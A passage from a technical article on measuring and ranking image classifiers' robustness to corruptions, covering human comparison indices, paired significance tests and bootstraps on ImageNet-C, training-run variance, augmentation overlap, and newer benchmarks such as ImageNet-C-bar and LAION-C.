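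The MRSI is less reliable for ranking models because a model can get a lower MRSI by making fewer errors. If the model's accuracy in the fourth row rose from 50% to 70%, its HMRI would improve to 0.93, but its MRSI would fall to 0.029, because its lead over people would stay the same while the area that lead is divided by would grow.

### The experiment and its results

Shen and colleagues recruited 7,718 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and tested them on 14 corruptions. Nine of these are in ImageNet-C, counting Gaussian blur from its extra validation types. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 broad classes. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000-class outputs to the same 16 classes. No participant saw the same photograph twice, whether clean or corrupted.

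Removing participants who failed the checks left about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on clean ones. The corrupted-image answers come to around 5,000 per corruption, or 125 per bin if spread evenly. An accuracy of 80% measured from 125 answers has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the human curves depend a good deal on the smoothing.

The model test sets have 50,000 images per corruption. Shen and colleagues measured how much of the scale these sets cover by counting a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images.

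| Corruption | Scale covered by ImageNet-C | Scale covered by the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59.0% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56.4% | 97.4% |
| Defocus blur | 53.8% | 92.3% |
| Shot noise | 46.2% | 59.0% |
| Frost | 43.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 43.6% | 87.2% |
| Impulse noise | 38.5% | 64.1% |
| Motion blur | 33.3% | 97.4% |
| Frosted glass | 33.3% | 94.9% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption as the new sets, so its gaps come from its fixed settings, not from a shortage of images. The new sets also have gaps for shot and impulse noise. The strength of these noises rises exponentially with the setting, so a random setting rarely produces faint noise, and the fitted curve fills in the missing part.

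For Gaussian noise, ImageNet-C has almost no images with a visible change below 0.5, which affected the models' ranking. SIN, a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, is more accurate on ImageNet-C than SIN_IN_IN, which was also trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. SIN_IN_IN does better on the continuous scale. NoisyMix and NoisyMix_new, two versions of a method that trains on noisy blends of images, perform almost equally on ImageNet-C, but NoisyMix_new does better on the continuous scale.

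The SIN result is plausible, since a network that never trained on ordinary photographs should do relatively poorly on photographs that have barely changed. The ImageNet-C ranking can still be right for strong noise, because the two tests weight faint and strong noise differently. A tester who expects mostly faint noise should prefer the second ranking.

None of the 21 networks in the study reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy on Gaussian noise, but three did for consistency: DINOv2-giant, DeiT-B and a ConvNeXt-L with a modified first stage. These three were also more accurate than people once the visible change exceeded 0.85. So an image that people fail to classify may still contain enough information to classify it. Human accuracy is better used to judge which model errors are hard to excuse than to set a limit on what a model can do.

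The largest gaps were on blur, and the published figures for an ordinary ResNet-50 show roughly how large they were. The last column can be calculated from the other three, because $\text{HMRI}\times A^h$ and $A^m\times(1-\text{MRSI})$ both equal the area that lies under both curves.

| Corruption | ResNet-50's average accuracy | HMRI | MRSI | People's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 53.2% | 0.635 | 0 | 84% |
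| Frosted glass | 46.8% | 0.569 | 0.003 | 82% |
| Frost | 42.9% | 0.521 | 0.011 | 81% |

Fine-tuning this network on about 12,000 corrupted training images raised its HMRI on frosted glass to 0.770. Because the training and test corruptions were of the same kind, this is weak evidence that the network became more robust in general.

### The cost of human data

Collecting human answers is expensive, and each new corruption requires new ones. For *SATBench*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2022) paid 193 people $20 each, $3,860 in total, to classify clean, noisy and blurred ImageNet images under time pressure. They discarded the data of 45 people who missed the required response time too often, so each usable participant cost about $26. The LAION-C paper also reports a human experiment, but most corruption sets have no human results.

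Shen and colleagues found that their human curves for four kinds of noise were statistically indistinguishable, as were those for five kinds of blur. One curve could therefore serve for each group, which would reduce 14 measurements to seven. For new corruptions, they propose a quick check in which people see pairs of images and say whether the same corruption produced both. If the answers are no better than guessing, the tester reuses the existing curve. The check takes about five minutes, while measuring a new curve takes five and a half hours.

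Only the human testing can be reduced this way. The networks still have to be run on every test, because most of them did better relative to people on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, even though the human curves for the two were alike. The human curves may also differ by an amount too small to detect with 5,000 answers.

### The choice of scale

VIF suits changes to pixels, such as noise and blur, but not geometric changes such as rotation. Even where it applies, corruptions that change an image by the same visible amount can differ in how hard they make it to classify. In Shen and colleagues' data, human accuracy starts to fall quickly at different points on the scale for different corruptions.

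A different image measure would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others, which would change both indices. If the last fifth in the invented example took up 40% of the scale and the other four fifths shrank to 15% each, the HMRI would rise from 0.875 to 0.886 and the MRSI from 0.031 to 0.050, even though every answer stayed the same.

Xu and colleagues avoid image measures and place each distortion by its effect on human accuracy. They convert accuracies to logits, then compute

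$$\Delta=\frac{\bar{l}_d-\bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}},$$

where $\bar{l}_d$ and $\bar{l}_{ud}$ are the average human logits on distorted and undistorted images, and $s_{ud}$ is the standard deviation on undistorted ones. With their undistorted values of 2.14 and 0.28, a condition in which everyone scores 70% gets $(0.85-2.14)/0.28$, or about −4.6. Blur and noise with the same score are equally hard for people, which VIF can't guarantee. The drawback is that every condition needs human data before it has a place on the scale, and four people per condition is not many.

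### Viewing time and answer options

Human accuracy also depends on how much time people are given. Subramanian and colleagues had people answer at a beep that sounded 500 to 1,500 milliseconds after the image appeared. Accuracy rose with the time allowed on clean, noisy and blurred images alike, and was higher still without a deadline.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) found a larger effect in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. With unlimited time, people recognised 98.9% of rotated objects, compared with 70.1% for the best of five vision networks. When the image appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, human accuracy fell towards the networks' level. The study tested unusual poses rather than corruptions, and the researchers had selected nearly half of the rotated images because another network got them wrong. Another model, Gemini 1.5 Flash,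 reached 97.7%, close to human accuracy with unlimited time.

Shen and colleagues chose a viewing time of 200 milliseconds to make the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. With more time, people would probably have done better and the models' HMRI would have been lower. For a buyer looking to replace an inspector who has no time limit, the relevant comparison uses a longer viewing time.

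The number of answer options matters because people can guess. If someone recognises a share $k$ of the images and guesses evenly among $n$ options on the rest, the expected accuracy is

$$k+\frac{1-k}{n}.$$

For $k=60\%$, the expected accuracy is 80% with the two options that Ollikka and colleagues offered and 62.5% with 16. Testing people on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is impractical because they would have to memorise the list. The human comparison therefore covers broad classes such as "dog", and a good HMRI is not evidence that a model can tell dog breeds apart in fog.

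### Equal accuracy with different errors

Suppose a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 corrupted images correctly. They might fail on the same 20 images or on two entirely different sets of 20, and the accuracy curves would be identical in both cases. Error consistency measures the overlap. If their accuracies are $p_i$ and $p_j$, they should both be right or both be wrong by chance on a share

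$$c_{\text{exp}}=p_ip_j+(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

of the images, which is 68% here. With $c_{\text{obs}}$ as the observed share, the error consistency is

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

If a human and a classifier each misclassify 20 of 100 images, their error consistency is 1 when they misclassify the same 20, 0.375 when they have ten errors in common, and −0.25 when they have none. A stricter measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the images that both get wrong and measures how often they choose the same wrong label. Both measures correct for chance agreement.

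Xu and colleagues applied both measures to 31 models. Overall, no model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other. The errors of vision transformers resembled human errors less than those of convolutional networks did under mild distortion, but more under severe distortion. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found that transformers came closest to people in accuracy. A model can apparently approach human accuracy while failing on images that people find easy.

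Whether a model's errors should resemble human errors depends on how people will use the model. Xu and colleagues argue that human-like errors are easier to predict and to accept. But if a person and a model check the same images, different errors are an advantage, because each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A tester can compute error consistency for a hosted service too, if the human answers are available for each image.

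## Deciding whether one model really ranks above another

The overlap between two classifiers' errors also determines how precisely a test can rank them. Every accuracy figure comes from a limited set of photographs, and another set of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. Because of this sampling error, a one-point lead may be real or may only reflect which photographs were in the set.

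### Separate and shared images

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar photographs. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

A model that scores 60% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy, here about 3 points, contains the true accuracy roughly 95% of the time.

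Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for comparing two models. He wrote for testers of language models, but the formulas suit any test with right and wrong answers. If models A and B get separate batches, their errors add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{separate}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}.$$

Two batches of 1,000 images and accuracies near 60% give 2.2 points, even if the batches are equally difficult.

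On a shared batch, an unusually hard photograph tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out of the difference. Only photographs that exactly one model gets right affect the difference at all. If A alone is right on a share $a$ of the images and B alone on a share $b$, the difference in accuracy is $a-b$, and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

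If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of 1,000 shared images, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 1.0 point. If the models were tested on separate batches, each would need about 4,800 images for the same precision.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 shared images.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 550 | 65 |
| A wrong | 35 | 350 |

Model A scores 61.5% and model B 58.5% on the same test images. The 95% interval for A's lead is 1.0 to 5.0 points, so A is probably better. If the models had been tested on separate batches of images, the same scores would give an interval of −1.3 to 7.3 points, which would leave the order uncertain. Each model's own interval extends about 3 points either way, so the two overlap, and a reader who saw only those error bars might wrongly call the result a tie. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)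 argues more generally that one error bar per model on a leaderboard can't replace comparisons between pairs of models.

### McNemar's test

If A and B are equally accurate, a photograph that only one of them gets right is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, measures how surprising the observed split would be. With $n_A$ photographs that only A gets right and $n_B$ that only B gets right, the test statistic is

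$$\chi^2=\frac{(|n_A-n_B|-1)^2}{n_A+n_B}.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the models were equally accurate. The 65-to-35 split gives 8.41, and a value at least that high would occur about 0.4% of the time. The formula is an approximation, so testers calculate the exact coin-toss probabilities when few images separate the models. *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) does this when there are fewer than 25 such images.

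The same lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the models disagree. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) contrasts a classifier that does better on 2% of the images and equally well on the rest with one that does better on 30% and worse on 28%. Both lead by 2 points. On 1,000 images, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about two in a million for the first split (20 to 0) and 43% for the second (300 to 280).

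A small test set can easily miss a real lead. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), the new model alone is right on 6% of cases and the old model alone on 4%. A test set of 2,000 cases detects this 2-point lead nearly 80% of the time. By the same calculation, 1,000 cases detect it about half the time and 500 about a quarter.

### How similar the errors of real models are

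*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models. Averaged over all 2,145 pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%, so nearly a third of the test set had no effect on how any two models ranked.

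The average pair therefore disagreed on 15% of images instead of 38%. With 50,000 images, that lowers the standard error of a small difference from 0.28 points to 0.17. The reduction may be smaller on corrupted images, or when comparing a convolutional network with a transformer, because Mania and colleagues tested mostly convolutional networks on clean photographs.

The more models researchers measure on one test set, the more likely it is that some scores will be badly wrong by chance. At ImageNet's usual accuracy, a standard calculation allows about 257,000 models if every score is to be within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Taking the models' similarity into account raises that number about fourfold.

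Comparing many models also makes false positives more likely. A leaderboard of 24 models has 276 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 14 significant differences even if all the models were equally accurate. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. Differences found with paired tests often remain significant after this correction. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) gives an example with 10,000 images, where one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. The better classifier is right on 40 images that the other gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the other gets right. This difference remains significant after correcting for up to 4,545 comparisons.

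### Seventy-five versions of each photograph

ImageNet-C has 3.75 million images, made by corrupting each of 50,000 photographs in 75 ways. If a sofa half hides a dog in the original photograph, the dog is hard to recognise in all 75 versions. The results on these versions are therefore not independent, and putting $n=3{,}750{,}000$ into the formulas above makes the standard error far too small.

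Let $\rho$ be the correlation between a model's results on two versions of the same photograph, where 0 means that the results are unrelated and 1 that they are always the same. If $\rho$ is equal for all pairs of the $m$ versions, the correct standard error is the naive one multiplied by

$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With $m=75$ and an assumed $\rho$ of 0.3, the standard error grows by a factor of 4.8. For a model with 40% accuracy, it rises from 0.025 points to 0.12, so the 3.75 million images give as much precision as about 160,000 independent ones. Miller found a similar effect on a real test of 250 school mathematics questions, each in ten versions, mostly translations. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one.

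The formula also helps a tester who can collect only 50,000 answers per model. Running all 75 versions of 667 photographs gives a standard error of about 1.1 points under the same assumptions. Using all 50,000 photographs once each, with the corruptions and severities spread evenly among them, gives about 0.2 points. Either way, each of the 75 error rates comes from about 667 images. The second plan is better for ranking models, provided that every model gets the same images, but it makes comparisons between corruptions less precise because each corruption is applied to different photographs.

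### The bootstrap for a robustness index

Miller regards the formulas as sufficient for plain averages. The mCE is an average of ratios, so it is easier to estimate its error with the bootstrap, a method that imitates new test sets by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. To compare two models on ImageNet-C, a tester follows these steps:

1. Make a table with one row per original photograph, showing whether each model, including AlexNet, was right on each of the 75 versions.
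2. Draw 50,000 rows at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some photographs will appear several times and about 37% not at all, but every drawn photograph keeps all 75 versions and all the models' results.
3. Recompute the error rates, the CEs and both models' mCEs from the drawn rows, and record the difference between the mCEs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

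*SPARC* (2026) uses this procedure with 5,000 repetitions for a system that matches images with text. It warns that the paired option in SciPy, a common software library, doesn't identify which records come from the same image, so the tester has to supply the grouping.

AlexNet's results belong in the table and are resampled with the other models' results, because they are the denominator of each corruption error (CE). *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) also resamples the numerator and denominator of its ratios together. A tester who has only AlexNet's published error rates can treat them as constants, which changes the interval somewhat.

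Published averages are not enough to do any of this. A record of which of the 3.75 million images a model classified correctly takes less than half a megabyte, so there is little excuse for not publishing it.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) computed bootstrap confidence intervals for a benchmark of 52 models and 17 corruptions that scores how closely a model's errors match those of people. The gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between models were not significant. Rankings by mCE should be steadier, because mCE is computed from more images than the 160 to 640 per condition in the human experiments.

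### Variation between training runs

A bootstrap over photographs treats each trained network as fixed. But training involves random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the images, so two runs of the same method produce different networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) compares 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in these choices, using corrupted images of severity 5.

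| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

For pixelation, the variation between runs is more than ten times the sampling error from 50,000 images. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so a new method's 3-point gain on pixelation in one run may be due to chance. Clean accuracy doesn't help identify a lucky run, because its correlation with accuracy on each corruption was too weak to distinguish from zero.

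The correlations between corruptions were equally weak, which should help good and bad luck cancel out over 15 types, but the average can still vary between training runs. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with their method eight times, and its average accuracy on ImageNet-C ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Clean accuracy stayed between 68.2% and 68.5%.

All eight runs of the new method beat the 32.9% from the network without it, which supports the paper's claim that the gain is not due to luck. But the paper reports only one run of that baseline. If the baseline varies between runs as much as the new method does, the average gain of 2.5 points has a standard error of about 1.1, nearly all of it from the single baseline run. A few more baseline runs would have strengthened the evidence more than another eight runs of the new method.

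A buyer choosing between two finished networks can ignore variation between training runs, because they will use those exact networks. A claim that one training *method* is better requires several runs of both. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) accounts for this variation by randomly drawing training runs with replacement, then photographs within each run. With only three runs per method, however, one draw in nine will consist of the same run three times, so the resulting interval is rough. With so few runs, it is best to publish every run's score as well.

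### Leaving out corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the 15 corruption types by hand, and the bootstrap keeps that list fixed. *PaintBench* (2026), a test of image editing, notes the same limit in its own intervals, which cover a new draw of test items but not a different choice of tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found in *The Benchmark Lottery* that changing the tasks in several machine-learning benchmarks could considerably alter how methods compared.

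Drawing corruption types at random in the bootstrap would not solve this, because the 15 types are not a random sample from any larger population. Some also overlap, meaning that robustness to one tends to come with robustness to another. According to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), uneven overlap gives some kinds of robustness too much weight. For instance, the three similar noise types account for a fifth of the weight in the mCE.

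A simple check is to remove one corruption type at a time, then one group at a time, and see whether the order changes. In the 2019 results, VGG-19 with batch normalisation has a lower mCE than ResNet-18, although ResNet-18 does better on frosted glass, elastic transformation and pixelation. The following are VGG-19's leads, calculated from the rounded CEs.

| Corruptions included | VGG-19's lead in mCE |
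|---|---|
| All 15 types | 2.9 points |
| Any 14 types | 2.5 to 3.5 points |
| Without noise | 2.6 points |
| Without blur | 3.5 points |
| Without weather | 1.4 points |
| Without digital | 4.3 points |

Much of VGG-19's lead comes from the weather group, but it stays ahead in every row. Removing any single corruption type or group leaves the order of all seven networks in the 2019 ranking unchanged.

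Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested two networks that process an image at several scales, and reported mCEs of 73.3% for Multigrid and 73.6% for MSDNet, without error bars. Multigrid was noticeably better on noise. An average lead of 0.3 points over 15 corruption types is a total of 4.5 points of CE, so if Multigrid leads by more than about 1.5 points on each of the three noise types, MSDNet must be ahead on the other 12 types taken together.

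The tester should fix the list of corruptions before seeing any results. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares methods for training software to choose actions. A moderate random search found subsets of its benchmark that favoured different methods, even when the subsets were as large as complete benchmarks in earlier work. Someone who tries enough combinations of corruptions could probably find some that favour different image classifiers.

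### Reporting ties and split results

A very small test would give an interval that includes zero for almost any pair of models, so such an interval doesn't prove that two models are equally good. To claim a tie, the tester has to state in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is probably smaller. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with a margin of 3 points for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer that classify images of the digestive tract. It uses two one-sided tests, each against a 3-point lead for one of the models. Both tests reject such a lead at the 5% level when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −3 and +3 points.

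If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the images, the 90% interval for their difference in accuracy extends 1.6 points either way on 1,000 images, even when the measured difference is zero. Showing that they are tied to within 1 point requires at least 2,700 images. When the interval includes zero but also extends beyond the margin for a tie, the result should be reported as inconclusive, and a leaderboard can give both models the same range of ranks.

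If each model wins on different corruptions, the tester can report how much the weights would have to change to reverse the order. ResNet-18 leads VGG-19 by an average of 4.0 points of CE on its three best corruptions (frosted glass, elastic transformation and pixelation) and trails by an average of 4.7 on the other twelve. It would therefore rank first only if those three together had more than about 54% of the weight, instead of the 20% they have in the mCE. That weighting is unlikely for a general-purpose classifier but quite possible for one that mostly receives enlarged low-resolution images.

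## What a rank predicts about other corruptions and real photographs

Statistical tests can show that one model outperforms another on ImageNet-C, but a deployed model will receive images with corruptions that ImageNet-C doesn't contain. Whether the better model also does better on those images depends largely on why it did better on ImageNet-C. It may classify degraded images well in general, or its training images may simply have resembled the test images.

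### Training images that resemble the test

Most methods that lower error on ImageNet-C use data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images so that the network learns from many versions of each one. Developers usually leave out the exact corruptions used in the test. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) showed that this precaution isn't enough. They trained several networks on CIFAR-10, each with one kind of alteration but none with motion blur, and then tested them on motion blur. Networks trained on geometric alterations, such as shifted images, did much better than a network trained on clean images, while colour changes brought no gain. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each image, and a stack of slightly shifted copies looks much like a blur.

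To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues describe each change to an image by its effect on a separate network with ordinary training. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the features in that network's last hidden layer for image $x$, and let $t$ be a change such as a blur or a shift. Its position in the feature space is

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big],$$

the average movement of the features over a sample of images. Two changes are close together if they move the features in about the same way, even when they alter the pixels by quite different means.

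The distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption predicts error poorly. In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. As the share of impulse noise fell, this distance grew steadily, but error on impulse noise stayed low until there was almost none left in training, evidently because a network can learn a lot from rare examples.

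The Minimal Sample Distance (MSD) therefore counts only the closest augmentation:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

Here $A$ is a random sample of changes from the augmentation method (100,000 in the main experiment), and $c$ varies over random instances of one corruption. For example, suppose there are only two features and a corruption moves them by (4, 0) on average.

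| Augmentation method | Three sampled changes | Distance from their average | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | (4, 1), (0, 4), (−4, 1) | 4.5 | 1 |
| Narrow | (2, 1), (2, 0), (2, −1) | 2 | 2 |

The narrow method's changes are closer to the corruption on average, but one of the broad method's changes nearly reproduces it. The MSD therefore predicts a lower error for the broad method.

Mintun and colleagues tested this by training a network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine basic alterations. They then compared each combination's MSD with the network's error on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, reaching 0.90 for impulse noise and 0.86 for motion blur. It was weak for the other three types, pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

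A further experiment comes closer to showing cause and effect. The researchers drew 100,000 changes from AugMix, sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained networks on selected subsets. About 100 of the closest changes were enough to beat the full method, but only by around one point. Training on the most distant changes lowered the score by about five points.

A tester can compute the MSD without the model's weights, but must know how its developers altered the training images. The owners of hosted services rarely publish that information. The practical alternative is to test on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

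### ImageNet-C-bar

Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar for this purpose. They adapted 30 new corruptions from online image filters and noise patterns, each at ten strengths that left the image recognisable to people. They assembled 100,000 candidate sets of ten corruptions at five strengths each. An ordinary network's average error on each candidate set had to be within one point of its error on ImageNet-C. Without this condition, the search would probably have picked the most damaging corruptions, since these also tend to move the features furthest.

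For each corruption in a candidate set, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, then averaged the distances over the set. They kept the ten corruptions that contributed most to this average, including sparkles, a checkerboard that hides parts of the image, concentric waves, and distortion like that of light passing through water. They fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's results, so they weren't choosing corruptions to make particular methods fail.

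The table shows results for ResNet-50 networks. AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of ordinary image edits, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches. The last column gives each method's gain on ImageNet-C-bar as a share of its gain on ImageNet-C, with both gains measured against ordinary training.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
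| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| ANT | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

Every augmentation method has a higher error on the new set. Patch Gaussian and the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix both lose 7.3 points, but the combination still ranks first and keeps over half its gain. Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth and falls from fifth place to seventh. Methods that alter images in many different ways generally carry over better, probably because one of their changes is more likely to resemble an unfamiliar corruption. (ANT and the two DeepAugment networks had different training settings, so their gains over ordinary training are less exact.)

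Mintun and colleagues also tested five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation. Three of them had a lower error on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so the new set isn't simply harder.

The result still depends on the choice of corruptions. When the checkerboard and blue noise are excluded, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as ordinary training at 57.4%. Blue noise looks similar to impulse noise to people, although the two are far apart in the feature space. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch may be a failure of their measure. If so, even ImageNet-C-bar makes these methods look more robust than they are.

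On the CIFAR-10 version of the new set, Patch Gaussian raised the error on colour fringes, a common lens fault, from 42.9% to 59.5%.

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, report Tiny ImageNet accuracies on both kinds of test for newer methods. Mixup and CutMix blend or splice pairs of training images along with their labels. The researchers' own method adds computer-generated images to the training set, repaints many images in the style of artworks, and applies random edits.

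| Training method | Clean images | The 15 ImageNet-C types | C-bar types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 24.7% | 31.0% |
| AugMix | 62.4% | 36.1% | 34.0% |
| Mixup and CutMix | 68.3% | 30.3% | 38.2% |
| The researchers' method | 73.1% | 49.3% | 44.7% |

AugMix beats Mixup and CutMix by 5.8 points on the original corruption types but trails them by 4.2 points on the new ones. The higher clean accuracy of Mixup and CutMix may explain part of this reversal. The researchers' method ranks first on both the original and new types, although each figure is the best of three runs.

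On CIFAR-10, Siedel and colleagues added noise to a training method that blanks out parts of images. Accuracy rose by 12.2 points on the original corruption types but by only 3.0 on the C-bar types. They had excluded the test sets' noise types from training, so the larger gain didn't require training on the exact test corruptions.

Training directly on a test corruption is easier to detect when developers disclose it. The entry that RobustBench flags for training on Gaussian noise has 85.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. A network with the same architecture, trained with a method called RLAT, has 84.10%. Gaussian noise accounts for one-fifteenth of the score, so an extra 14 points on Gaussian noise alone would explain the 0.94-point lead. A tester could drop Gaussian noise from every model's average, but the flagged network might still have an advantage on shot and impulse noise, which look similar.

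### LAION-C and models trained on web images

Developers who train on hundreds of millions of web images can't easily keep the test corruptions out of their training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched the LAION-400M collection and readily found pictures resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions. This supports the suspicion that web-trained models score well on ImageNet-C partly because they saw similar corruptions in training.

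Their benchmark, LAION-C, has six distortions meant to be rare even on the web.

| Distortion | What it does | Mildest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each small tile with another picture of similar colour | tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 4 to 20 shifted regions |
| Vertical Lines | redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes | strokes 1 to 8 pixels high |
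| Geometric Shapes | covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 to 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance Checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

(The paper's text describes the Mosaic setting as the number of tiles per side, but its table calls it a tile size, which fits the results better.)

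Li and colleagues chose 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and tool, excluding any that showed objects from two classes. They applied six distortions at five strengths to each photograph, producing 131,040 images. They set the strongest level so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than chance.

They tested 58 vision models and two multimodal chat models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the five strengths. EVA, ViT and BEiT are transformers.

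| | Average | Mosaic | Glitched | Vertical Lines | Shapes | Stickers | Luminance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G | 67.5% | 48.8% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 81.0% | 53.4% | 97.2% |
| EVA02-L | 66.8% | 53.6% | 78.2% | 58.2% | 76.4% | 40.6% | 93.6% |
| ViT-H | 57.3% | 45.2% | 69.8% | 51.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 88.2% |
| BEiTv2-L | 47.7% | 52.4% | 63.2% | 44.8% | 11.8% | 43.8% | 70.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9% | 28.0% | 20.8% | 18.8% | 21.2% | 7.0% | 23.4% |
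| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 42.8% | 65.1% | 45.4% | 54.2% | 36.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2% | 34.9% | 46.2% | 37.0% | 60.9% | 38.1% | 84.4% |
| Best person | 55.2% | 58.0% | 78.7% | 55.3% | 40.4% | 35.7% | 63.4% |
| Average person | 47.0% | 50.8% | 71.0% | 43.6% | 34.3% | 29.1% | 53.1% |

The two multimodal models date from 2024, so their scores shouldn't stand in for the scores of models in use in 2026. Their test does show how to score a service that answers in words. The researchers listed the 16 classes in the request, with examples of each, and required the model to choose one class even when it was unsure.

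### Has ImageNet-C stopped separating models?

Strong models plateau on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes as LAION-C, while their LAION-C scores remain far apart. The 16-class ImageNet-C therefore seems saturated for the strongest models, meaning they score so highly that their results no longer distinguish them.

The full 1,000-class version still leaves more room for improvement than the 16-class version. BEiTv2-L, the best network in the survey by Wang and colleagues, misclassifies about 22% of the corrupted images in the full version. Some of these errors come from wrong labels or from images that nobody could recognise, but others come from confusing similar classes, and the 16-class version mostly doesn't count those mistakes.

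Li and colleagues report that scores for nine LAION-trained models have a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other benchmarks. The larger figure probably overstates how much the models differ, probably because it also includes differences between distortion strengths. The four LAION-trained networks with published averages score between 36.4% and 57.3%, with a standard deviation of only 10 points.

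Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on the full ImageNet-C, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between ImageNet-C and LAION-C is 0.66. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests minus the share in the opposite order. Ignoring ties, 0.66 means that 83% of pairs keep their order and 17% reverse it. An ImageNet-C rank is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to the order on quite different distortions. Leaving out the weaker models probably lowered the correlation, because a strong model and a very weak one rarely change places.

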